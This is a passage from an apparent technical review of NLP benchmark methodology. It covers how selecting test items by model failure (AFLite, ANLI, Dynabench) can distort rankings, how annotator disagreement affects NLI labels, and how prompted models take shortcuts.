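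3. A new model can therefore get a high score by making fewer mistakes than the adversary or simply by making different ones.
4. A leaderboard based on such a test gives researchers a reason to build models that are "different without being better".

For instance, a team could pretrain its model only on text that the adversary had never seen, so that the two models would rarely make the same odd mistakes. A low score on such a test is not informative by itself either, because any model would score zero on a test made up only of its own mistakes, however rare they are.

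Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a good benchmark. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of selecting by failure.

| Criterion | Requirement | Effect of selecting by failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A clearly higher score means a model is better at the task, so the test covers the full range of relevant language and artefacts alone cannot earn a high score | Removes some artefacts, but also some of the range |
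| Reliable annotation | Test labels are correct, and ambiguous items get separate treatment | Collects wrong labels, because a good model "fails" on them |
| Statistical power | The test is large or hard enough to detect differences that matter | Helps, because hard items separate strong models |
| Disincentives for biased models | The benchmark reveals harmful social biases and does not reward them | None in particular |

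The main reason to select hard items is statistical power. A few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80 to 81 per cent. An improvement from 98 to 98.1 per cent removes the same proportion of errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items, according to Bowman and Dahl. The usual formula for two independent samples gives about 12 times as many. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

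### How the better model can lose

Selecting test items by model failure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a pool has 1,000 items and the test set consists of the 100 that model A gets wrong.

| Model | Errors in the pool | Accuracy on the pool (%) | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on A's failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 92 | 60 | 40 |

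C is the best model on the pool, but B beats it by 20 points on the test. Sixty of B's errors are among the 900 discarded items, compared with only 20 of C's. In general,

accuracy on A's failures = 1 − *e* × *s* / *a*

where *e* is the new model's error rate on the pool, *s* is the share of its errors that A also makes, and *a* is A's error rate. For B this gives 1 − 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.10 = 0.60, and for C it gives 1 − 0.08 × 0.75 / 0.10 = 0.40. If *s* were the same for every model, the test would rank them exactly as the pool does. The practical question is how much *s* varies between real models, and it should be highest for close relatives of the adversary.

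The case also assumes that the pool is a fair sample of the task. If A got most of its 900 right answers by exploiting artefacts, C may have done the same, in which case its lead on the pool would mean little. People who filter datasets usually have this possibility in mind.

### AFLite

An algorithm can select hard items from an existing dataset much more cheaply than people can write new ones. The best-known algorithm of this kind is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019) as a cheaper version of an earlier filter that had to retrain a full model at every step. AFLite works as follows:

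1. Train the adversary model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the adversary to convert each remaining example into a vector.
2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on the vectors in one part, and have it label the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. For each example, calculate the share of these predictions that were right. This is its predictability score.
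4. Remove the most predictable examples, up to a fixed number, provided that their scores reach a threshold.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a target size.

With a threshold of 0.75, for instance, the algorithm can remove an example that the classifiers labelled correctly 34 times out of 40 (0.85), but not one they labelled correctly 26 times out of 40 (0.65). Researchers don't have to specify in advance which artefacts to look for.

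In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI with three adversaries. The table gives percentage accuracy after filtering both the training and the test data.

| | Unfiltered SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
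| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Humans | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Filtering with RoBERTa cut the training set from 550,000 to 92,000 examples, but the smaller size explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. RoBERTa still scored 88.3 per cent on unfiltered SNLI when trained on 92,000 randomly chosen examples. The hypothesis-only score fell by 23.5 points, so the filter removed many artefacts. Human accuracy also fell by about 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may discard genuinely easy examples.

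The three models kept the same order under every filter, but the margins depended on the adversary. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on unfiltered SNLI, but by 9.6 points when BERT was the adversary and 5.6 when RoBERTa was. This pattern is consistent with each model sharing more errors with an adversary of its own kind.

### Eighteen models as adversaries

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this on a larger scale. They changed AFLite so that its classifiers learn only from training examples, then used these classifiers to remove easy items from the test data. They trained the models they were comparing separately, on the unfiltered training data, so any change in ranking came from the choice of test items. They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary and evaluated all 18 on each resulting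 test set. They did this for MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice commonsense datasets.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent on the full MNLI validation set. On the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45 per cent.

On MNLI and SNLI, model rankings changed from one adversary to the next, and strong adversaries distorted them most. On the commonsense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, though not in a consistent order. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining items may be so hard that models are mostly guessing, which makes their order partly random.

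The second interpretation must explain some of the instability. With the strongest adversary, all 18 models scored between about 35 and 45 per cent on MNLI and SNLI, so models next to each other in the ranking were about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

When Phang and colleagues tested each model on items filtered with that same pretrained model (the adversary), almost all fell in the ranking, typically by several places, and none rose. Chance does not explain this, because random reshuffling would have moved some models up, especially weak ones. The weakest models also did slightly better on three of the four datasets as the adversary got stronger, which makes sense if weak models share more errors with weak adversaries.

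The filter also left a higher proportion of items with disputed labels. In the full MNLI validation set, 88.5 per cent of annotators' individual labels matched the gold label, compared with 73.2 per cent among the items left by the strongest adversary. The lowest possible figure is 60 per cent, because a gold label needs at least three of the five votes, so annotators can have been unanimous on at most a third of the remaining items. Some of the remaining items may be hard but clear, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Either way, the comparison between models depends heavily on the labels that people were least sure of.

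The results on ANLI are more tentative. Phang and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI's validation sets. About half the models performed at chance on round 1, and most did on rounds 2 and 3, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in those two rounds, scored well below chance. A question-answering dataset collected in a similar way gave broadly similar results. Because only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for these datasets, Phang and colleagues do not draw firm conclusions about adversarial collection.

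### Moving targets and several adversaries

Defenders of adversarial collection reply that no single test set has to last. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced *Dynabench*, an online platform that continues ANLI's rounds and applies the same method to three other tasks. They argue that for systems used in critical settings, worst-case performance matters more than average performance. When annotators find a weakness, developers can train the next round of models on it.

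Kiela and colleagues anticipated most of the objections. They accept that annotators might concentrate on one weakness and that later models might forget what was learned earlier, so they recommend testing models on every round and on good static test sets. Because the examples may also depend too closely on one adversary model, they used two models with different architectures for the fourth round of NLI. Collecting examples this way is expensive, at about $1.00 per ANLI example compared with $0.50 for SNLI's validated examples and $0.64 for MNLI's, but they argue that a longer-lasting benchmark could justify the cost.

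Using several adversaries helps, but how much depends on which models are in the group. In the invented case, suppose the test set contains every item that A, B or C gets wrong. All three got the discarded items right, so the test set includes all their errors and ranks C first, as the pool does. A new model D could still make mistakes on the discarded items. When Kiela and colleagues ask how to account for such future models, they answer "Obviously, we can't", and hope that a varied group of good models will be close enough.

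Dynabench also offers a measure that avoids this problem, the validated model error rate, which is the share of all attempts in which a writer fooled the model and other people confirmed the label. If different writers attack each model separately, the rates can be compared without using one model's failures to test another. Bowman and Dahl endorse such contests alongside conventional benchmarks. But the rates need careful reporting. Kiela and colleagues give a rate of 33 per cent for NLI. This cannot be the overall rate for all four rounds, because about 99 per cent of the examples come from ANLI, where the rates were between 8 and 18 per cent.

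*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses repeated rounds of this process under the idealised assumption that annotators always find a model's errors. After each round, the next model trains on a mixture of the original data and all the errors found so far. Each model reaches an error rate of at most *ε* on its training mixture. The paper proves that a majority vote of the first three models has an error of the order of *ε*², provided the original data are similar enough to the target. If *ε* is 10 per cent, this is about 1 per cent, up to a constant factor. Further improvement is not guaranteed after three rounds.

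Later models can fail on examples that earlier models got right. A model with 10 per cent error on a mixture of three equal parts can be wrong on at most 30 per cent of any one part, but with ten equal parts, it can have the same overall error and be wrong on all of one part. Shirali and colleagues prove that progress can stall, though not that it always will, and they observed similar limits in simulations on two datasets. A more complex design that runs several such processes and combines their models can reduce the error to the order of *ε*³.

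Wrong labels also make the problem worse, because they account for a growing share of a model's apparent failures as the model improves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are mislabelled and the model gives the correct answer on all of them. If it also makes 80 real mistakes, 20 per cent of its apparent failures are labelling errors. Once it has improved to 20 real mistakes, half of its apparent failures are labelling errors. Shirali and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which the data increasingly concentrate on mislabelled examples. ANLI's verifiers removed most such errors, but AFLite has no comparable check.

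### Adversarial examples as training data

Examples that are unsuitable for ranking models can be useful for training. But training experiments are still relevant to the argument, because if selection removes necessary skills, models trained on the selected examples should do badly on ordinary ones.

The 20-round NLI study by Wallace and colleagues is the best evidence for writing adversarial data against a model that is regularly retrained. RoBERTa trained on such data reached 84.4 per cent on the expert-written test, compared with 93.2 for people. ALBERT, which had not been an adversary, also improved, from 83.1 per cent with the ordinary data to 85.8 with the adversarial data, or 16 per cent fewer errors. RoBERTa made 26 per cent fewer errors, so part of the benefit may have been specific to that model.

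Retraining the model also seems to have made writers repeat themselves less. Wallace and colleagues measured how closely each hypothesis resembles its nearest match. The data written without a model scored 41.2, those written against a fixed model 41.9, and those written against the retrained model 39.5. However, the collected data include verified attempts that failed to fool the model, so the study does not show what happens when researchers keep only the examples that fooled it. The study also compared its training methods on an ordinary test set, the one the experts wrote.

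In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled it. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages either with a model to fool or without one. They then made two datasets of equal size from the questions written against BERT, one of questions that fooled it and one chosen at random. The table compares these with the standard questions, which were written without a model. The first three rows count questions in validation sets of 1,130, and the last two give the percentage of answers that BERT got exactly right after training on each dataset.

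| | Standard | Adversarial, random choice | Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When" questions | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| "Who" questions | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| "What" questions | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test | 56.4 | 51.9 | 42.6 |
| Accuracy on questions written to fool RoBERTa | 9.1 | 12.4 | 11.0 |

Writers who were trying to fool BERT asked fewer questions about dates, and keeping only the questions that fooled it halved the number again, probably because BERT was already good at finding dates. This is direct evidence that selecting questions by model failure removes those that test skills the adversary model already has. Training on the selected questions also hurt performance on SQuAD. On nine of 12 datasets unlike the training data, BERT did significantly better after training on standard questions than after training on adversarial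 ones.

Besides lost coverage, wrongly marked answers may have contributed to the drop. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, and such errors should be more common among those counted as fooling BERT. Adding the original training data narrowed many of the differences, but with or without those data, the randomly chosen questions usually gave better results than the ones that fooled the model.

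The evidence from NLI is weaker. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, trained RoBERTa on samples of 8,500 NLI examples before training it on SuperGLUE's tasks. It averaged 71.0 with a sample from MNLI and 70.5 with one labelled ANLI, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. On GLUE's diagnostic set, it scored 44.6 with the MNLI sample and 39.8 with the ANLI sample. However, the ANLI sample came from a training set that combines ANLI with SNLI and MNLI. ANLI's own examples make up only about 15 per cent of that set, or roughly 1,250 of the 8,500 sampled, so the comparison provides little evidence about adversarial data.

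Bowman and colleagues also tried four new ways of collecting hypotheses, such as having workers edit a copy of the premise. All four weakened the artefacts, but none produced better training data than MNLI's method. So weakening artefacts does not by itself make examples more useful for training.

Filtering gave a better result when Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI that a milder version of AFLite had kept. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailed subsequence pairs rose from 28 to 46 per cent, whereas training on a random third lowered it to 20. Easy examples probably reinforce the overlap shortcut, so removing them can help even if it also reduces coverage.

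### Which claims survive

Selecting examples that the adversary fails still hides some of a new model's errors, because the test leaves out examples that the adversary gets right and the new model gets wrong. Using several adversaries reduces the number of hidden errors but cannot eliminate them for models outside the group. Selection also removes examples that test skills the adversary already has, and the counts of "when" questions are the clearest evidence of this. Repeated rounds can broaden what people write, but each round's test still leaves out most of what its adversary could do.

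The claim that such tests reward difference over quality holds less generally. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied newer benchmarks built by a panel of models, where a question is kept only if few members answer it correctly. Suppose a panel has four members and keeps a question if fewer than two are right. When exactly one of the other three is right, the panel keeps the question if the fourth member is wrong and drops it if the fourth member is right. The effect of a member's answer on which questions are kept can therefore only lower its own score. In one experiment, Li found that filling half the panel with related models also put other models from the same line at a modest disadvantage.

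However, Li found little sign that rankings changed more widely. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and half of the panel of models that filtered its questions came from the Llama-2 line. On the MMLU questions it kept, the unusual changes in ranking occurred mainly among models scoring near chance and among relatives of Llama-2. Li established no reversals among the panel's models and models unrelated to them. The danger is greatest when a test has one adversary, when close relatives of that adversary are among the models compared, or when scores are near chance. All three conditions apply to many comparisons on ANLI's later rounds. None of this evidence involves models built to exploit the selection, so it does not show how much a determined team could gain.

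A test can include a model's failures without hiding other models' errors if it also includes a random sample of the items that model got right. In the invented case, B is right on 93.3 per cent of those items and C on 97.8 per cent. Weighting the two parts by their shares of the pool gives each model's accuracy on the whole pool, which is 90 per cent for B (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 93.3) and 92 per cent for C (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 97.8). Building such a test from ANLI would require verified labels for a sample of the attempts that failed to fool the model.

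## When annotators disagree about the right label

Bowman and Dahl give the example of the premise "Ed ate a burrito" and the hypothesis "Ed ate a sandwich". They expect most speakers of American English to say that the hypothesis does not follow, but some pedants and regulators count a burrito as a sandwich. Both groups understand the premise but use the word "sandwich" differently, so more careful labelling would not resolve the disagreement, and a gold label can only record the more common usage.

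Bowman and Dahl separate this kind of disagreement, label variation, from two others. Annotators sometimes misread a pair or click the wrong button, and these errors can be corrected. Guidelines can also leave a question open, such as whether both sentences describe the same event, and these can be rewritten. Correcting errors and rewriting guidelines do not resolve label variation.

Treating the majority label as the gold label can make a model look better than people. If 70 per cent of annotators choose one label for each item and 30 per cent choose another, a typical person who answers honestly matches the gold label 70 per cent of the time. A model that has learned from the training data which label is more popular can match it every time.

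### Whether the disagreement is noise

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 short pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MNLI and one of the RTE sets. Fifty crowdworkers rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After the researchers removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

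If raters shared one answer and differed only in care, their ratings of a sentence pair would scatter around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted the rest with a single bell curve and with a mixture of several, and checked which predicted the ten better. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20 per cent of all pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight. The mixtures rarely predicted the held-out ratings worse than the single curve did, so the second group of raters was usually real. For one pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

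The 20 per cent only approximates the share of pairs with a disputed label, because two clusters of ratings can both lie on the entailment side of the slider.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagreed because isolated sentences lack context. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for a full paragraph as the premise. Longer texts are more tiring, which would by itself spread the ratings. But the evidence that the ratings formed two separate groups also grew from words to sentences, and paragraphs did not reduce it.

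### ChaosNLI

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the usual three labels and collected 100 annotations for each pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, plus a set from a related task. They chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. To keep out careless workers, they mixed in easy items with near-unanimous answers and blocked anyone who scored below 75 per cent on them.

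The most common label among the 100 collected for each pair differed from the original gold label for 25 per cent of the relabelled SNLI pairs and 32 per cent of the relabelled MNLI pairs. The relabelled pairs were those with the closest original votes in each dataset, so the changes amount to about 5 per cent of MNLI's matched development set. Many of the changes probably occurred because the original vote was small. If 60 per cent of people would choose neutral and 40 per cent entailment, a majority of five annotators will choose entailment 32 per cent of the time. With 100 annotators, this happens about 2 per cent of the time.

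Some of the old labels look like plain errors. Three of the five original annotators said a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Annotators remained divided on other pairs. For example, the new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral on whether a person gliding with a parachute is "falling to safety".

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined 450 MNLI pairs and found ten sources of disagreement. They grouped these under sentence meaning, the guidelines and annotator behaviour.

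| Source of disagreement | Premise → hypothesis (shortened) | Entailment / neutral / contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning: a probable inference | A speaker calls something absurd, and Sir James nods. → Sir James thinks it's absurd. | 63 / 35 / 2 |
| Guidelines: same person or not | Jahangir's wife built this for her father, a Mughal Prime Minister. → Jahangir was Mughal Prime Minister. | 24 / 45 / 31 |
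| Guidelines: questions | Where is art? → What is the place of virtue? | 1 / 59 / 40 |
| Behaviour: ignoring small additions | 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty. → 58% are empty, said the report. | 97 / 3 / 0 |

The art and virtue pair has no correct label, because questions are neither true nor false and the guidelines don't define contradiction between them. When annotators do agree, their label may still be wrong. In the hospital pair, 97 people chose entailment, but on a strict reading the answer is neutral because the premise doesn't mention a report.

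### Measuring disagreement

Entropy measures how divided annotators are over a pair:

H(*p*) = − Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* log₂ *p<sub>k</sub>*

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of annotators who chose label *k*. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees, 1 for an even split between two labels and 1.58 for an even split among three.

In one ChaosNLI pair, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." Of 100 annotators, 69 chose contradiction, 31 chose neutral and none chose entailment. The answer depends on whether the speaker is advising against annexation or only predicting how Cubans would react. The entropy of these labels works out to 0.89 bits. The average is 0.80 for ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs, and other figures in the paper imply about 1.07 for its MNLI pairs.

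The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, such as the annotators' votes *p* and a model's probabilities *q*. It compares each with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

divergence = ½ Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln(*p<sub>k</sub>*/*m<sub>k</sub>*) + ½ Σ *q<sub>k</sub>* ln(*q<sub>k</sub>*/*m<sub>k</sub>*)

Nie and colleagues report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Judging by their figures, they used natural logarithms, so the distance ranges from 0 to 0.83. A model might, for example, give the Cuba pair probabilities of 5 per cent for entailment, 70 per cent for neutral and 25 per cent for contradiction.

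1. The average distribution is 2.5, 50.5 and 47 per cent.
2. The annotators' sum is 0.31 ln(0.31/0.505) + 0.69 ln(0.69/0.47) = 0.114.
3. The model's sum is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.025) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.505) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.47) = 0.105.
4. The divergence is half the total, 0.110, and the distance is √0.110, or 0.33.

The table compares this invented model with three other invented sets of answers.

| Answers to the Cuba pair | Entailment / neutral / contradiction (%) | Top answer matches gold label? | Distance from the 100 votes |
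|---|---|---|---|
| Another 100 people | 0 / 36 / 64 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Model leaning to neutral | 5 / 70 / 25 | No | 0.33 |
| Model certain of contradiction | 0 / 0 / 100 | Yes | 0.35 |
| Equal probabilities | 33 / 33 / 33 | – | 0.38 |

Accuracy and distance from the human votes measure different abilities, because the model that is certain of the gold label is slightly further from the votes than the model that gets the label wrong.

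### How disputed labels affect model scores

Disputed gold labels can hide a large gap between models and people. Nie and colleagues collected a further 100 labels from a separate group of people for each of 200 pairs per dataset. On the MNLI pairs, this group scored 66 per cent against the original gold labels, and RoBERTa-large scored 67.4 per cent. Against the new majority labels, the group scored 86 per cent and RoBERTa-large 63.5 per cent.

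The nine models in that study also predicted poorly how people's votes would split. On MNLI, their average distance from the human votes was about 0.31, no better than the 0.30 from giving every label the same probability. The distance between the two groups of people was 0.07. Larger models were not consistently better. Accuracy fell from about 90 per cent on the pairs where people agreed most to about 50 per cent on those where they agreed least, so most of the remaining errors on SNLI and MNLI involved disputed pairs.

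*Lost in Inference* repeated the comparison with six newer models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. This time larger models matched the human votes better, and the match improved steadily during training. On MNLI, all six came closer to the votes than a baseline that gives each label equal probability, but they were still much further from the votes than two groups of people are from each other. The different method may explain part of the change since 2020. The older models had trained on hundreds of thousands of single gold labels, which rewards certainty even on disputed pairs, whereas the newer ones were given only a few examples in a prompt.

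Switching to the new majority labels raised the six models' accuracy on the MNLI pairs from 55.9 to 60.0 per cent on average. The paper's averages show a gain of 5.1 points, but they don't match its figures for the individual models. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, rose from 64.0 to 69.7 per cent.

The researchers also read 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. The model labelled the Cuba pair neutral, as 31 people had. In another pair, the premise is that the speaker expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's "the best". The gold label is neutral, but the model and 66 of 100 people chose entailment.

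This is good evidence that a wrong answer on MNLI often isn't a failure of understanding, but it doesn't show that the model makes no real mistakes. Even with 40 ambiguous errors out of 40, the true share of unambiguous errors could be as high as 7 per cent. The examples in the paper all come from ChaosNLI, whose pairs Nie and colleagues selected for disagreement. If the rest do too, ambiguity would also be common among the pairs the model got right. The paper includes one such case, where the model's "correct" answer of contradiction had 40 votes and entailment had 48.

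### Telling errors from variation

A count of votes cannot show whether a minority label is a mistake or a reasonable reading. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people trained in computational linguistics label 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs and write a sentence to justify each label. The annotators could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 justifications made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own justification for it.

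In one pair, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise includes no upper limit, and both later stood by that reason. One chose entailment and another chose contradiction, and both later rejected their own reasons. But two of the other three annotators accepted the reason for contradiction. Under the definition, the contradiction label is therefore an error because the annotator who chose it later rejected the reason, even though half the group found that reading sensible.

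By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (15 per cent) were errors. The paper also states that 37.6 per cent of the pairs contained errors that the annotators themselves identified. That figure must count pairs with any rejected justification, because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 26 per cent of 500 pairs. Removing the errors left an average of 1.5 labels per pair, which means that much of the disagreement remained.

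Weber-Genzel and colleagues then compared ways of finding the errors. Each method ranked all the labels from most to least likely to be wrong, and the table gives the share of the top 100 that were errors.

| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| Fewest votes among ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | 35 |
| Fewest votes among the four annotators | 42 |
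| GPT-4, given the justifications | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from the other three annotators | 47 |

Labels with few votes were more likely to be wrong, but most of the least popular labels were still defensible. A few annotators who explained their labels were more useful than a hundred who only voted. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) fits a statistical model to the same data to separate the difficulty of each sentence pair from consistent differences between annotators.

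### Reasoning models

Many recent models write out a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This could lead them to consider other readings or to commit to one. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). On the MNLI pairs, reasoning brought six of the seven closer to the human votes, and the average divergence fell from 0.085 to 0.078, but accuracy fell for five. On SNLI, accuracy rose for all seven and the divergence fell for six.

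These figures appear to be divergences, so they can't be compared directly with the human distance of 0.07 in ChaosNLI, which is the square root of a divergence. A divergence of 0.078 corresponds to a distance of about 0.28, far above the human figure.

Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning written by the others. On MNLI, the choice of reasoning text explained 99.5 per cent of the variance in accuracy, while the choice of model explained 83 per cent of the variance in divergence. So models given the same reasoning pick nearly the same answers but distribute the remaining probability differently. The share of the variance in accuracy explained by the text rose from 65 to 99.5 per cent in the last tenth of the reasoning, where a conclusion usually appears.

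Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines the top answer but calibrates the rest poorly. However, nearly every combination of model and reasoning text brought the answers closer to the human votes. If all the texts help by a similar amount, the choice of text will explain little of the variance in divergence, even though reading one reduces it.

### What this means for hard test sets

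Test sets built from a model's failures tend to accumulate pairs whose labels people dispute, as the AFLite experiments showed. ANLI guards against this by requiring two verifiers, out of at most three, to agree with the writer's label. If the verifiers are drawn at random from a population in which a share *q* would agree with the writer, the chance that a pair passes is *q*²(3 − 2*q*).

| People who agree with the writer (%) | Chance that the pair passes (%) |
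|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 22 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 78 |
| 95 | 99 |

Verification therefore removes nearly all clear mistakes but lets many disputed pairs through. If only 30 per cent of people share the writer's view of a pair, a model that predicts the majority reading will be marked wrong, so such pairs are especially likely to reach the verifiers.

*Adversarial NLI* reports a Fleiss's kappa between 0.68 and 0.72 for ANLI's development and test sets, similar to SNLI's 0.70. But those sets exclude the pairs that failed verification, which raises agreement. *NOPE* (2021), a paper about presuppositions, reports less agreement on ANLI than on SNLI. Annotators were unanimous on 41.6 per cent of ANLI pairs and 58.3 per cent of SNLI pairs, and had no majority on 13.0 per cent of ANLI pairs and 2.0 per cent of SNLI pairs. Unanimity was lower on ANLI even though it has fewer votes per pair, which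 should make unanimity easier.

Verifiers cannot catch an assumption they share with the writer. One ANLI premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The gold label is entailment, and both verifiers agreed because they were working in 2019, when those ages were correct. The adversary model predicted contradiction, which would be the better answer in any later year.

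Collecting 100 labels for each of ANLI's 3,200 test pairs would show which pairs annotators disagree on. This would cost about $16,000 at ChaosNLI's top rate of 50 cents for ten labels, though ANLI's longer premises would probably require higher pay. Researchers could then report accuracy separately for pairs with high and low agreement.

HANS avoids one kind of dispute, because McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment". Applying the same merger to three ChaosNLI pairs shows how far it goes:

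| Pair | Votes with three labels | Entropy | Votes with two labels | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annexing Cuba | 0 / 31 / 69 | 0.89 | 0 / 100 | 0 |
| Jahangir as Prime Minister | 24 / 45 / 31 | 1.54 | 24 / 76 | 0.80 |
| Falling to safety | 50 / 50 / 0 | 1.00 | 50 / 50 | 1.00 |

Merging neutral and contradiction into one label removes disagreements between those two, but not disagreements between entailment and neutral. This limitation matters little for HANS, because grammar and the meanings of a few function words determine nearly all its answers. Crowdworkers made many more errors on it than linguists did, and most of those errors were probably misreadings. Nie and colleagues recommend scoring models against the full distribution of human labels, but on HANS this would reward a model for copying people's mistakes.

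## Shortcuts in models prompted without training on the dataset

McCoy and colleagues traced BERT's failures on HANS mainly to its fine-tuning on MNLI. Most people now leave a language model's weights unchanged and give it a prompt containing the premise, the hypothesis and a question, sometimes with a few solved examples. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned on MNLI can't have learned the dataset's artefacts that way, so if it still answers that "The lawyer called the judge" entails "The judge called the lawyer", the error must have another source.

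| Possible source | What the model could learn there | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Facts about the world, and which words tend to occur together | Keep the hypothesis but change the premise or the names |
| Examples in the prompt | Which label to prefer, and for what kind of pair | Compare answers with and without the examples |
| Fine-tuning | The artefacts of the training dataset | Compare the same model with and without fine-tuning |

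*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between the first and last rows. A bias towards remembered facts comes from pretraining, while the hypothesis-only bias comes from artefacts learned in supervised training. Both make the premise matter less than it should.

In practice, it is hard to separate the sources of a prompted model's shortcuts. SNLI and MNLI are public, so a model's pretraining text may include their labelled pairs. Developers may also include NLI examples when they train a model to follow instructions, and they rarely publish those data. The claim that a prompted model has never learned from MNLI is therefore often an assumption.

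### Base models need examples

The six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models in *Lost in Inference* are all base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The prompt gave the premise and hypothesis, listed the three labels as options A, B and C, and ended with "Answer:". The model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

Without examples in the prompt, all six models did poorly on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and the third round of ANLI. One solved example improved their scores considerably, but using more than three or four added little. With examples, the best models reached 80 to 90 per cent on some of the datasets. On ANLI, the larger models scored far above a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70 per cent.

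One example can't teach a model what entailment is, so the models must already have had much of the ability. The prompt contained no instructions, and the example may have shown the models what kind of answer to give. A base model's failure without examples is therefore weak evidence that it relies on a shortcut.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to testing base models for reasoning at all. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, correct or not. A textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be doing what it learned to do. Chan and colleagues also argue that researchers can't assume a base model's errors will recur in an instruction-tuned model, because the two have different training objectives.

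Models can also give correct answers by accident. Chan and colleagues describe a mechanism in language models that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by suppressing the name that has already occurred twice. The same rule would validly complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C". But it would also put "C" after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", which is a fallacy.

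The first objection is weaker when the prompt contains correctly solved examples, because a correct answer is then the likely continuation. The second still applies to *Lost in Inference*, which included no instruction-tuned models.

### Whether the models had seen the tests

High scores could also come from test items in the pretraining data. To check this, *Lost in Inference* looked for sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that a test item shared with the pretraining text. It then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the items with little or no overlap.

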